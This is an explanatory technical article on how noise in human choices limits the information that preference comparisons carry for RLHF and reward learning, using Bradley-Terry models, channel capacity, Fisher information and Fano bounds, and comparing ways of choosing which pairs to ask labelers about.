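# How human noise limits the information in preference feedback

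## A human answer as the output of a noisy channel

People give preference feedback when they compare, choose or rate things so that someone else can learn what they want. Psychologists and economists have long studied such answers, and developers of language models now collect them in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Each answer depends partly on what the person values and partly on chance, such as whether they read the second option properly. Information theory, the mathematics of communication over unreliable links, provides a way to measure how much information each answer carries about the person's preference.

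In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. A labeler who picks one summary today may pick the other next week without changing their mind about what makes a summary good. On a subset of these tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, but those figures mix noise with differences of taste between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to measuring noise alone. Ten people saw the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small group, and the scale had an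 "about the same" option, so some of the 24 changes may be moves to that option rather than reversals. Still, weaker preferences were less stable, as the standard models of choice predict.

### From utility to choice probabilities

Those models give each option a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The utility gap Δ (also called the reward difference) is how much more the person values one option than the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, every option has a positive strength, and the first option wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If strength equals exp(β × utility), dividing top and bottom by the first option's strength turns this into

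P(first option wins) = σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity they always pick the option they value more. Its inverse, 1/β, is the temperature, so a higher temperature means noisier choices. The person picks the better summary 60% of the time when the utility gap between the two summaries is 0.41 times the temperature, 75% of the time at 1.10, 90% at 2.20 and 99% at 4.60. Someone who picks it 75% of the time gives the same answer on two independent occasions with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

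Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because only differences enter the formula. The formula contains β and Δ only as a product, so nobody can tell a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one from one pair's choice frequencies alone. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, a network that learns to score summaries from the labelers' choices, has no separate β. Training minimises −log σ(score of the chosen summary − score of the rejected one), so the scores measure utility in units of the labelers' temperature. Lambert describes this approach as still the canonical way to build a reward model and an approximation that often works well.

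Boltzmann-rational choice extends the same idea to any number of options. The person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its utility). With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at β = 1, and the best option's probability rises to 95.0% at β = 3. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule by assuming that people settle for choices whose reward is, on average, within some margin ε of the best available. The Boltzmann rule is the distribution with the greatest entropy under that assumption, which means it assumes nothing else about how people choose. A larger ε gives a smaller β.

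They argue more generally that many kinds of feedback fit this rule once we specify the options the person was choosing from and the behaviour each option stands for. The options are often implicit. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and the robot can learn from that choice.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Itself |
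| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Switching off | Pressing the button, or doing nothing | The robot halting where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All behaviours consistent with the instruction, equally weighted |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

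Jeon and colleagues do not claim that the scheme covers every type of feedback. Their list omits scores on a numerical scale. The closest type on it is reward and punishment, which they interpret as a comparison with an expectation.

### Signal, noise and distortion

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. In his model, a sender transmits a signal, noise disturbs it, and the received signal is a function of both. For preference feedback, the signal is the person's preferences, the noise is whatever else varies from one occasion to the next, and the received signal is the answer. Shannon distinguished noise from distortion, which always changes a given signal in the same way. A receiver who knows the distortion can undo it, as long as it never turns two different signals into the same one. Noise can't be undone this way because its effect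 on a given signal varies.

The scheme assumes that there is a signal, and in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this for a good deal of annotation. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but measurable preference, as a choice model assumes. But the order of presentation or surface wording could also produce the 75%, and people with no opinion give answers too. Frequencies alone do not distinguish these cases. Consistent answers may also fail to measure what the developer intended, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers every time but to a different question.

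So the arithmetic that follows assumes that the person has a utility for each option and that their answers scatter around it independently from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think preferences are likely to be stable where one response is clearly better than the other. The assumption is much less certain on contested questions of value.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

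Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin flip has one bit, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.811 bits, and one that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.081. Entropy does not grow in proportion to the number of possible answers. Shannon's example of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has 1.75 bits, while four equally likely letters have 2 bits.

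Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the preferences. It equals the entropy of the preferences before the answer minus the entropy that remains afterwards. It also equals the entropy of the answer minus the part of that entropy due to noise. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon gives the example of a line that sends 1,000 equally likely binary digits a second and garbles 1% of them. The line carries 919 bits a second, fewer than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit. If the noise makes each output digit a coin flip, the line carries no information, even though half the digits are still correct by chance.

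The same calculation applies to a person. Suppose an observer thinks a labeler is equally likely to value the first or the second summary more, and the labeler names the one they value more 75% of the time. The observer's uncertainty is one bit before the answer and 0.811 bits after it, when the odds are 75 to 25. The answer has therefore conveyed 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. It still takes up a full bit in the dataset, because both answers were equally likely, but 0.811 of that bit is noise.

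The figure depends on what the observer believed beforehand. If the observer was already 90% sure that the labeler preferred the first summary, an answer of the same reliability conveys 0.070 bits on average. An unexpected vote for the second summary would make the observer less certain, lowering their confidence that the labeler preferred the first from 90% to 75%.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a channel allows over all distributions of its input. For a labeler who errs 25% of the time whichever summary is better, mutual information is highest when each summary is equally likely to be better, which gives a capacity of 0.189 bits. In practice the error rate changes with the utility gap, so the capacity of a real comparison depends on β and on the gaps available. Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate up to capacity with as few errors as desired by encoding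 long messages. Labelers do no such encoding, so for preference feedback capacity is only an upper limit. For example, two answers could carry at most 0.377 bits, but two independent answers about the same pair carry 0.332, because part of the second repeats the first.

Under the data processing inequality, a later record that depends on the person's preferences only through their answer cannot have more mutual information with those preferences than the answer had. If a faulty form flips one answer in ten, the 75% labeler looks 70% reliable, and the record carries 0.119 bits. No reward model, however large, can recover the lost 0.070 bits from that record. A model may still predict the labeler's preferences well by using information about other people or other questions.

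### What the bits are about

So far the unknown has been which option the person values more. An answer can also give an observer information about how much more they value it, or about the parameters of their reward function. The reward function is the rule that assigns a utility to every possible summary, for instance by weighting coverage and accuracy. The same answer can carry different amounts of information about each of these unknowns.

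Suppose a preference is equally likely to be weak or strong, and equally likely to favour either summary. The labeler picks the better summary 60% of the time when the preference is weak and 90% of the time when it is strong. Over many pairs the labeler is right 75% of the time, and an answer conveys 0.189 bits about which summary is better, as before. It conveys 0.280 bits about the direction and size of the gap together. The four possibilities start at 25% each. After a vote for the first summary, the probabilities are 45% for a strong preference for the first, 30% for a weak preference for the first, 20% for a weak preference for the second and 5% for a strong preference for the second. Strong and weak preferences are still equally likely overall, but if the vote was correct, a strong preference is more likely than a weak one. The extra 0.091 bits come from this link between the strength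 of the preference and whether the vote was correct.

A single comparison also gives 0.280 bits about the whole reward function, provided the observer knows how each candidate function scores the two summaries, because the answer depends on the function only through the gap between those scores. But identifying the whole function takes more information. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate people whose reward function has three parameters with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidates, or 6 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Singling out one candidate would take at least 6 error-free comparisons, or at least 32 if answers were always 75% reliable, even if no two of them overlapped. Real questions do overlap, and some give no information about parts of the function. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two robot paths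 that end at the same goal but differ in whether they cross a rug, so the answer gives no information about how much the person cares about reaching the goal.

A figure in "bits per interaction" can therefore be interpreted only if its author states both the unknown and the prior, which is what the observer believed before asking. In the examples above, the 75% labeler's answer provided 0.189, 0.280 or 0.070 bits, although the labeler's overall reliability stayed the same. Jeon and colleagues' formula for the information a robot can expect from a question includes the robot's current belief about the reward function. Each answer changes that belief, so the expected information from the same question changes too.

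### Why no method of inference can beat the mutual information

Log loss scores a probabilistic guess by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, so a confident mistake raises the loss sharply. An observer who ignores the answer has an average log loss equal to the prior's entropy. One who updates by Bayes' rule, with a correct model of the person's noise, has an average log loss equal to the entropy that remains after the answer. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which Chan and colleagues use as an upper bound on how far any inference procedure can improve on the prior. The bound holds because any other way of turning answers into beliefs has an average log loss equal to the remaining entropy plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the correct belief, which is never negative.

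With the 75% labeler and an even prior, an answer can at best reduce the observer's average log loss from 1 bit to 0.811. An observer who treats the answers as 90% reliable only gets down to 0.944. One who treats them as 95% reliable averages 1.136 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit they would have had without asking. Chan and colleagues found the same kind of damage in simulation when the observer had the wrong model of a person's errors. The bound does not measure the value of a decision, because a bit about a trivial preference lowers log loss as much as a bit about an important one.

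## How much one comparison can carry at a given rationality level

The capacity of 0.189 bits for a labeler who is right 75% of the time assumes a fixed error rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rationality coefficient β and the widest available utility gap determine the most information one comparison can carry.

### The cap and the gaps that reach it

Suppose the utility gap Δ always lies between −B and B, where a positive gap means the person values the first option more. At rationality level β, they choose the first option with probability q = σ(βΔ). Let H(q) be the entropy of an answer with that probability. The mutual information between the answer and the gap is the overall entropy of the answer minus the average of H(q) over the possible gaps.

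Take any gap strictly between the extremes. Its q lies between σ(−βB) and σ(βB), so some lottery over the two extreme gaps would make the first option win equally often. Replace the gap with that lottery. The overall frequency of each answer stays the same, so the first term does not change. The second term falls, because binary entropy is a concave function: the entropy at an average of two probabilities is higher than the average of their two entropies. The replacement therefore gains information, and repeating it for every intermediate gap leaves only −B and B. Those two gaps are equally noisy, and the first term reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equally likely. The capacity is therefore

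C = 1 − H(σ(βB)) bits.

| βB | Accuracy at the extreme gap | Capacity (bits) | Answers per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.044 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.160 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.473 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.725 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.870 | 1.1 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much information an answer carries. An answer from someone who is right 73% of the time carries less than a sixth of the information an error-free answer could. Reaching 0.99 bits requires a βB of about 7.1, which means fewer than one mistake in a thousand answers.

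The cap also assumes that every pair is as far apart as the range allows. If the gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between −B and B, an answer at βB = 2 carries 0.186 bits about it, compared with 0.473 in the table. The answer carries less because many of those pairs have a gap that is small compared with the temperature, which leaves the person nearly indifferent.

Communication engineers have a similar result for receivers that keep only one bit of each reading. A Bradley-Terry chooser behaves like such a receiver, acting as if they sensed the gap plus logistic noise and reported only whether the total was positive. With Gaussian noise, the model becomes Thurstone's. For Gaussian noise and a limit on the signal's average power, *Transceiver Design with Low-Precision Analog-to-Digital Conversion* (2008) proves that two opposite inputs are optimal at every noise level, and that capacity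 is one minus the binary entropy of the error rate. *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better* (2012) is closer to preference feedback because it limits the signal's peak instead of its average, and the best inputs there are also the two ends of the range. The shape of the noise makes a modest difference. When B equals one standard deviation of the noise, capacity is 0.37 bits with Gaussian noise and 0.42 bits with logistic noise.

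Since capacity depends only on βB, doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this turns a pair that people label correctly 90% of the time into one they label correctly 75% of the time. Accuracy falls by a sixth, but capacity falls by almost two thirds, from 0.531 bits to 0.189. The paper's method, PBRR, uses preferences to repair a faulty reward function. In a simulated gridworld, its performance did not change when the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.1, but it degraded when the temperature doubled. The smaller rise would lower the capacity of the 90% pair only to about 0.47 bits, which is consistent with the unchanged performance.

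### Weak signals

When βΔ is small, σ(βΔ) is close to 1/2 + βΔ/4. Mutual information is also the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer's distribution at a particular gap and its distribution over all gaps. For two probabilities near one half that differ by ε, this divergence is about 2ε² nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Here ε is β/4 times the distance of the gap from its mean, so averaging gives

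I(Δ; answer) ≈ β²Var(Δ)/8 nats, or about 0.18 β²Var(Δ) bits.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this limit for any prior with finitely many possible gaps. The proof also covers a person with a fixed tendency towards one answer, such as the option shown first. If that tendency makes the person pick the first option 80% of the time when both are equally good, the information falls by a further 36%, even when the observer knows about the tendency.

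The approximation is accurate for small gaps but much too high for large ones. With gaps of ±B, it gives a cap of 0.045 bits at βB = 0.5, where the exact cap is 0.044. At βB = 2, it gives 0.72 bits, where the exact cap is 0.473.

Fisher information describes the same limit without a prior. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer responds to a small change in the gap. The slope of q with respect to Δ is βq(1 − q), and the variance of a yes-or-no answer is q(1 − q). Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives

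Fisher information about Δ = β²q(1 − q) ≤ β²/4.

A comparison carries the most information at q = 1/2, where the two options are equally good. Halving β at that point quarters the information. When one option is better, halving β also moves q closer to 1/2, which offsets part of the loss. If the gap is very wide, the information increases.

The inverse of the Fisher information is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so an unbiased estimate of one pair's gap from n independent answers has a standard error of at least 2/(β√n). Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the temperature (1/β) takes at least 64 answers, and reducing it to an eighth takes at least 256. Reward models need far fewer answers per pair because they pool answers across many pairs that share features.

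Choice frequencies depend only on the product of β and the gap, so an observer cannot recover β alone from any of these formulas. Xing shows that when both are unknown, their two-by-two Fisher information matrix has rank one, so further answers to the same question cannot separate them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) build this into their model in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* by dividing every difference in quality by a noise parameter, which they assume is known. A statement such as "this labeler has β = 2" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of utility. If the unit is the labeler's own temperature, β is 1 by definition and the Fisher information never exceeds 1/4.

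An experimenter can sometimes set the unit externally. Xing reanalyses 31,854 judgements by 25 people of which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, with gaps of up to three steps in either direction. The pooled choices follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 per step, which is β in units of steps. Individual slopes range from 0.45 to 2.70. For a gap of three steps, the capacity is 0.80 bits at the pooled slope, 0.27 bits for the least sensitive participant and more than 0.99 bits for the most sensitive. In the actual data, a label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, because the trials also included smaller gaps and ties. The task had right answers, so these values show how much people can differ in β but not what β is for preferences.

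### A choice among more than two options

A choice among four options can carry up to two bits. Suppose one option is better than three equal alternatives by βB = 2, and the observer considers each option equally likely to be the best. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, the person picks the best option with probability e²/(e² + 3) = 71.1% and each of the others with probability 9.6%. All four answers are equally likely to the observer, so the answer has 2 bits of entropy. Of these, 1.32 bits are noise and 0.68 are about the preference, compared with 0.473 bits about the preference for a two-option choice at the same βB.

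| Options, one better by βB = 2 | Nominal bits | Chance of picking the better one | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 88.1% | 0.473 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 71.1% | 0.675 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 64.9% | 0.684 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 51.4% | 0.635 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 33.0% | 0.468 |

Adding options increases the information in a choice only up to five options, and adding more reduces it. Each added option is another wrong one the person might pick, and with sixteen options they pick the good one only a third of the time. A question with sixteen options could recover some of the lost information if about three of them were good. But the convexity argument for two options extends to any number, and it shows that a choice cannot carry more than 0.685 bits when no two utilities differ by more than twice the temperature. The limit is higher when utilities can differ by more, and at βB = 4 the choice among four options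 carries 1.62 bits.

This calculation leaves out the reader's effort. Reading sixteen summaries takes much longer than reading two, and a tired reader may well have a lower β.

### From bits to numbers of answers

The simplest thing to learn from a comparison is which option the person values more. Suppose the gap is either δ or −δ, and an observer wants to know which, with an error probability of at most α in either case. Xing's lower bound on the number of answers has three steps. The divergence between the distributions of one answer under the two hypotheses is βδ tanh(βδ/2) nats. For n independent answers it is n times as large. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far apart the two distributions of the whole record can be, and an error of α requires them to be at least 1 − 2α apart in total variation. Together these give

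n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ tanh(βδ/2)).

With βδ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 13.2, so the observer needs at least 14 answers. Counting bits gives a slightly stronger bound. An observer who starts with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, and an error rate of 5% leaves at most 0.286 bits. The answers must therefore supply at least 0.714 bits. Each answer supplies at most 0.044 bits, so the observer needs at least 17.

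Neither number is realistic for planning. If the number of answers is fixed in advance, the best procedure is a majority vote, which needs about 45 answers to get the error below 5%. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that can stop early. After each answer, the rule updates the probability that the first item is better, and it stops once that probability is above 1 − α or below α. Here it takes fewer than 25 answers on average.

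| βδ | Accuracy of one answer | Xing's lower bound, fixed number of answers | Gu and Xu's upper bound, average when stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 | 601 |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 53 | 96.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 14 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2 | 2.6 |

Apart from rounding, both columns have βδ tanh(βδ/2) in the denominator, so for small gaps, halving either β or δ roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. The table also assumes independent errors. If a labeler misreads the same sentence every time they see the pair, asking them again adds no information.

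Gu and Xu's main subject is sorting a whole list when each comparison is wrong with a fixed probability p. Without noise, sorting n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons. They prove that with noise the number grows by a factor of

1/(1 − H(p)) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)),

and that no algorithm can do better for long lists. The first term is the cost in bits: an ordering of n items takes about n log₂ n bits to specify, and each comparison supplies at most 1 − H(p). The second term is the cost of being sure about neighbours in the finished list, since every adjacent pair has to be right. With errors in 10% of comparisons the factor is 1.88 + 0.39 = 2.28. With errors in 25% it is 5.30 + 1.26 = 6.56.

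The first term is encouraging for preference feedback because someone who chooses each question in light of earlier answers can provide some of the error correction, even though labelers don't encode their preferences in long error-correcting messages. The result is still optimistic because it gives every pair the same error rate, whereas under Bradley-Terry people make the most errors on pairs that are adjacent in the ranking.

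A developer usually wants more than one ranking and has to pick a reward function out of many candidates. Fano's inequality relates the error in such a task to the information available. If M candidates are equally likely beforehand, an observer who picks the right one with error probability at most α must have received at least (1 − α) log₂ M − 1 bits. No answer supplies more than the capacity C, even when earlier answers determine the next question, so

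n ≥ ((1 − α) log₂ M − 1) / C.

The simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan use 64 candidate reward functions. Identifying the right one with a 5% chance of error requires 4.7 bits, which takes at least 108 answers at βB = 0.5, 30 at βB = 1 and 10 at βB = 2. The minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so for a million candidates it would be 113 answers at βB = 1.

Xing's version of the Fano bound replaces C with the largest divergence between the answer distributions of any two candidates. If one candidate can predict a gap of B where another predicts −B, the bound for 64 candidates at βB = 1 drops from 30 answers to 8. Both bounds are correct, but when gaps span the full range and signals are weak, Xing's is looser by a factor of about four because the pairwise divergence is about four times the capacity. Xing's version is more useful when all the candidates make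 similar predictions, because the divergence is then small regardless of the capacity.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, also puts the capacity of the human channel into Fano's inequality, and concludes that adding labels alone cannot push the error below a certain floor. This floor arises because Cao's learner acts on a single feedback message, so the capacity in the formula is that of one message. The bound above counts the information in all the answers, so enough answers always remove the obstacle. With 64 candidates and 0.473 bits, a learner that sees one message errs at least 75% of the time. After ten independent answers of the same quality, the inequality no longer rules out an error of 5%. Cao's conclusion would hold for repeated labels if the person formed one imperfect judgement and reported it repeatedly, because more reports of the same judgement cannot restore what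 it left out.

Estimating each item's quality on a numerical scale follows a similar pattern. Shah and colleagues show that with d items and n comparisons, the lowest achievable squared error is proportional to the squared temperature times d/n, up to factors that depend on the range of qualities relative to the temperature. They measure the error over the pairs in the comparison design. Where gaps in quality are small, doubling the temperature roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy, as expected from the Fisher information.

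Noise can reduce the information in each comparison without doing as much damage to the final system. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much true reward a model can gain from N comparisons, given a limit K on how far training may move it from its starting point. They model the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and find that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log N and K. Bradley-Terry noise lowers the constant in their guarantee for finite data but doesn't change this scaling, and its effect on the constant disappears when N and K are very large.

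The construction takes about √(2N) responses, compares every pair once, and scores each response by its share of wins, so the noise averages out over many opponents. The number of different responses then limits the gain, because the comparisons provide no information about any other response. With a generous limit K, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. If noise made a million comparisons only as informative as 100,000 clean ones, the gain would fall by less than a tenth under the same rule.

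The square-root-of-logarithm curve also fitted the experimental results well when labels were noisy, though the preferences came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the noise was simulated. Finding one good response is also easier than identifying a reward function, so a developer who needs to know how a person trades off accuracy against brevity is still limited by the Fano bound.

### The figure of 1 to 2 bits per comparison

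An answer that only names the better of two options carries at most one bit, because its entropy is at most one bit and its mutual information with anything else cannot exceed its entropy. Shah and colleagues noted this limit in 2015. In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) puts human feedback in RLHF at about 1 to 2 bits per comparison, which is impossible for such an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even one bit would require an infinite βB.

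Nixon's main text qualifies the headline figure by limiting binary comparisons to one bit and reserving the range of 1 to 2 bits for answers that also state the strength of the preference. According to a footnote, a five-point scale could carry log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, but human noise reduces this, and the resulting range is a modelling assumption that Nixon did not derive. An appendix, however, applies the range to comparisons in general, and its formula for the minimum number of comparisons divides the required information by two.

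Suppose a task requires 100 bits. Dividing by two gives 50 comparisons. With binary answers at βB = 2, the task would need at least 212, and with a labeler who is right 75% of the time, it would need at least 530. Fifty is still a valid lower bound for binary answers, but anyone who planned for 50 comparisons would collect less than a quarter of the data they needed. Nixon does not offer the formula as a numerical forecast, because nobody knows how to measure the required information for a real model and a real person.

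For graded answers, 2 bits may be too high or too low. A five-point answer can carry at most 2.3 bits, so it carries 2 only if noise removes no more than 0.3. Nixon presents no measurements of how consistently people use such a scale.

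## Near-indifferent options and the choice of questions

When two options are almost equally good, the person's answer is close to a coin flip and carries almost no information about which they value more. Yet the Fisher information about the utility gap, β²q(1 − q), is largest at q = 1/2, where the person is indifferent. A developer choosing pairs for labelers needs to know whether to avoid close pairs or look for them.

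The answer depends on both terms of the mutual information:

I(preferences; answer) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | preferences)].

The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own noise.

If β = 1 and the gap is equally likely to be +3 or −3, the observer can't predict which option the person will pick, so the answer has one bit of entropy. The person picks the better option 95.3% of the time, which leaves 0.275 bits of noise, so the answer carries 0.725 bits of information about which option is better. If the gap is instead equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the answer still has one bit of entropy, but the person picks the better option only 52.5% of the time. The noise is then 0.998 bits, and the answer carries about 0.002 bits of information. The observer is equally uncertain about both answers beforehand, but the first carries about 400 times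 as much information as the second.

Fisher information peaks at indifference because it measures only how well an answer distinguishes neighbouring gaps. When the observer already knows the gap to within a narrow range, mutual information in nats is about half the Fisher information multiplied by the variance of the gap. If the possible gaps are 2.9 and 3.1, an answer carries about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0018 bits if they are −0.1 and +0.1. So a close pair is more informative when the spread of possible gaps is the same. But if the possible gaps are −3 and +3, the variance is 900 times that for −0.1 and +0.1, which far outweighs the lower Fisher information at each value. The observer therefore learns most from pairs where the person has a clear preference that the observer can't predict.

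### Volume removal and information gain

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that a popular method for choosing questions ignores the person's noise. In their study, a robot shows someone two trajectories, the person picks one, and the robot learns how much weight they give to features such as speed or distance from obstacles. After each answer, the robot updates its estimate of the weights and picks the next question. It looks only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general.

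The popular method is volume removal. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The volume removed is the total probability lost before the robot rescales what is left to sum to one. If the robot expects the person to pick the first option with probability p, the expected volume removed is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This is largest when p = 1/2, whatever the reason for the even split.

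| Question, at β = 1 | Expected volume removed | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Person's noise (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Gap of +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Gap of +3 or −3 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Gap known to be +3 | 0.09 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 |

Under volume removal, a choice between two identical trajectories therefore counts as an optimal question, although the answer cannot change the robot's beliefs. Bıyık and colleagues prove this for any number of identical options. They also describe a robot that must learn how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be best. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 divides the range in half, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart. They argue that volume removal worked in earlier studies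 because the optimisation often stops at a local optimum, which may be a more informative question than the global optimum.

They instead choose the question with the highest mutual information between the answer and the weights. Identical options then get the lowest possible score. The robot needs no separate rule that favours easy questions, because the formula already subtracts the person's noise. Computing the score takes about as much work as volume removal.

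The researchers compared the methods in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They drew 100 random sets of weights and generated answers from the same choice model the robot used. The robot selected each question from 500,000 random ones. It learned faster with information gain in every task, as measured by how closely the direction of its estimated weights matched that of the true weights. Simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, especially in the early questions. They made only slightly fewer than with random questions, so much of the difference arose because volume removal selected unusually hard questions.

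In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations and 12 about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions easier to answer in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). After these two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each method's learned weights, and they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). These results are better evidence than the experiments with simulated answers, where the robot had the correct model of human error. But the samples were small, and participants had ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent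 answers.

The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing one question at a time comes provably close to the best possible sequence. The journal version by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, no longer makes this claim. Such a guarantee requires that earlier answers never make a question more informative, but a surprising answer can. If an observer is 90% sure which summary the 75% labeler prefers, asking yields 0.070 bits on average. After a surprising answer, asking the same question again, with independent noise, would yield 0.143 bits.

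The same effect undermines a stopping rule that both papers present as optimal. The robot assigns every question a cost in bits and stops when even the best question costs more than the information it is expected to provide. At a cost of 0.075 bits, the observer in this example would stop under this rule. But asking once, and asking again only after a surprising answer, yields on average 0.015 bits more than it costs. The proof doesn't cover this strategy because it considers only sequences of questions fixed in advance. The rule is still a reasonable approximation, though it can stop too early when the observer is confident and possibly wrong.

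### Choosing pairs for reward models and rankings

For language models, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose pairs of responses by their Fisher information. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features taken from the last layer of a neural network. If x is the difference between two responses' features and p is the predicted chance that the labeler picks the first, the pair contributes

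x xᵀ p(1 − p)

to the Fisher information matrix for the weights. Two identical responses contribute nothing because x is zero, even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum.

Under this formula, pairs with moderate gaps are the most informative. With a single feature, widening the difference x raises x² but pushes p towards 0 or 1. For a given weight, the product is largest when the gap is about 2.4 times the temperature, where the labeler picks the better response 92% of the time. A pair they get right 62% of the time provides only 13% as much information about the weight, and one they get right 99.75% of the time provides 20%. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with very large gaps to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

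With many features, the contributions form a matrix, and one common rule picks the batch of pairs that maximises its determinant. This discourages batches in which every pair measures the same combination of features. One version also adds the information from earlier labels. If the remaining uncertainty about the weights is roughly Gaussian, its entropy depends on the logarithm of the determinant, so maximising the determinant approximately maximises information gain.

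Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They report that two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the last layer, performed best and most consistently. Another rule, entropy sampling, picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 1/2. It shares volume removal's flaw of giving the top score to two identical responses. A different rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap, whose answers the reward model can already predict. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts also made labelling more efficient.

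Entropy sampling does better in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to rank items such as school essays from pairwise judgements. The paper compares six ways of choosing pairs on synthetic data with 5 to 25 items, 5 to 30 comparisons per item and five noise levels, running each method 50 times in every setting. At low and moderate noise, picking the pair with the least predictable result recovered the ranking best. This fits the entropy formula. With almost no noise, the subtracted term is close to zero for nearly every pair, so an unpredictable answer is also an informative one.

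Entropy sampling's lead shrank as noise increased. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to spread the items' estimated scores apart, relative to their uncertainty, produced better rankings, though entropy sampling still gave better estimates of each item's probability of holding each rank. A rule that minimises the expected entropy of the ranks, which is the closest of the six to information gain, did worst at moderate noise. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that looking one step ahead made it explore too little. The rule also relied on approximate updates, so the experiment doesn't show how an exact version would have performed.

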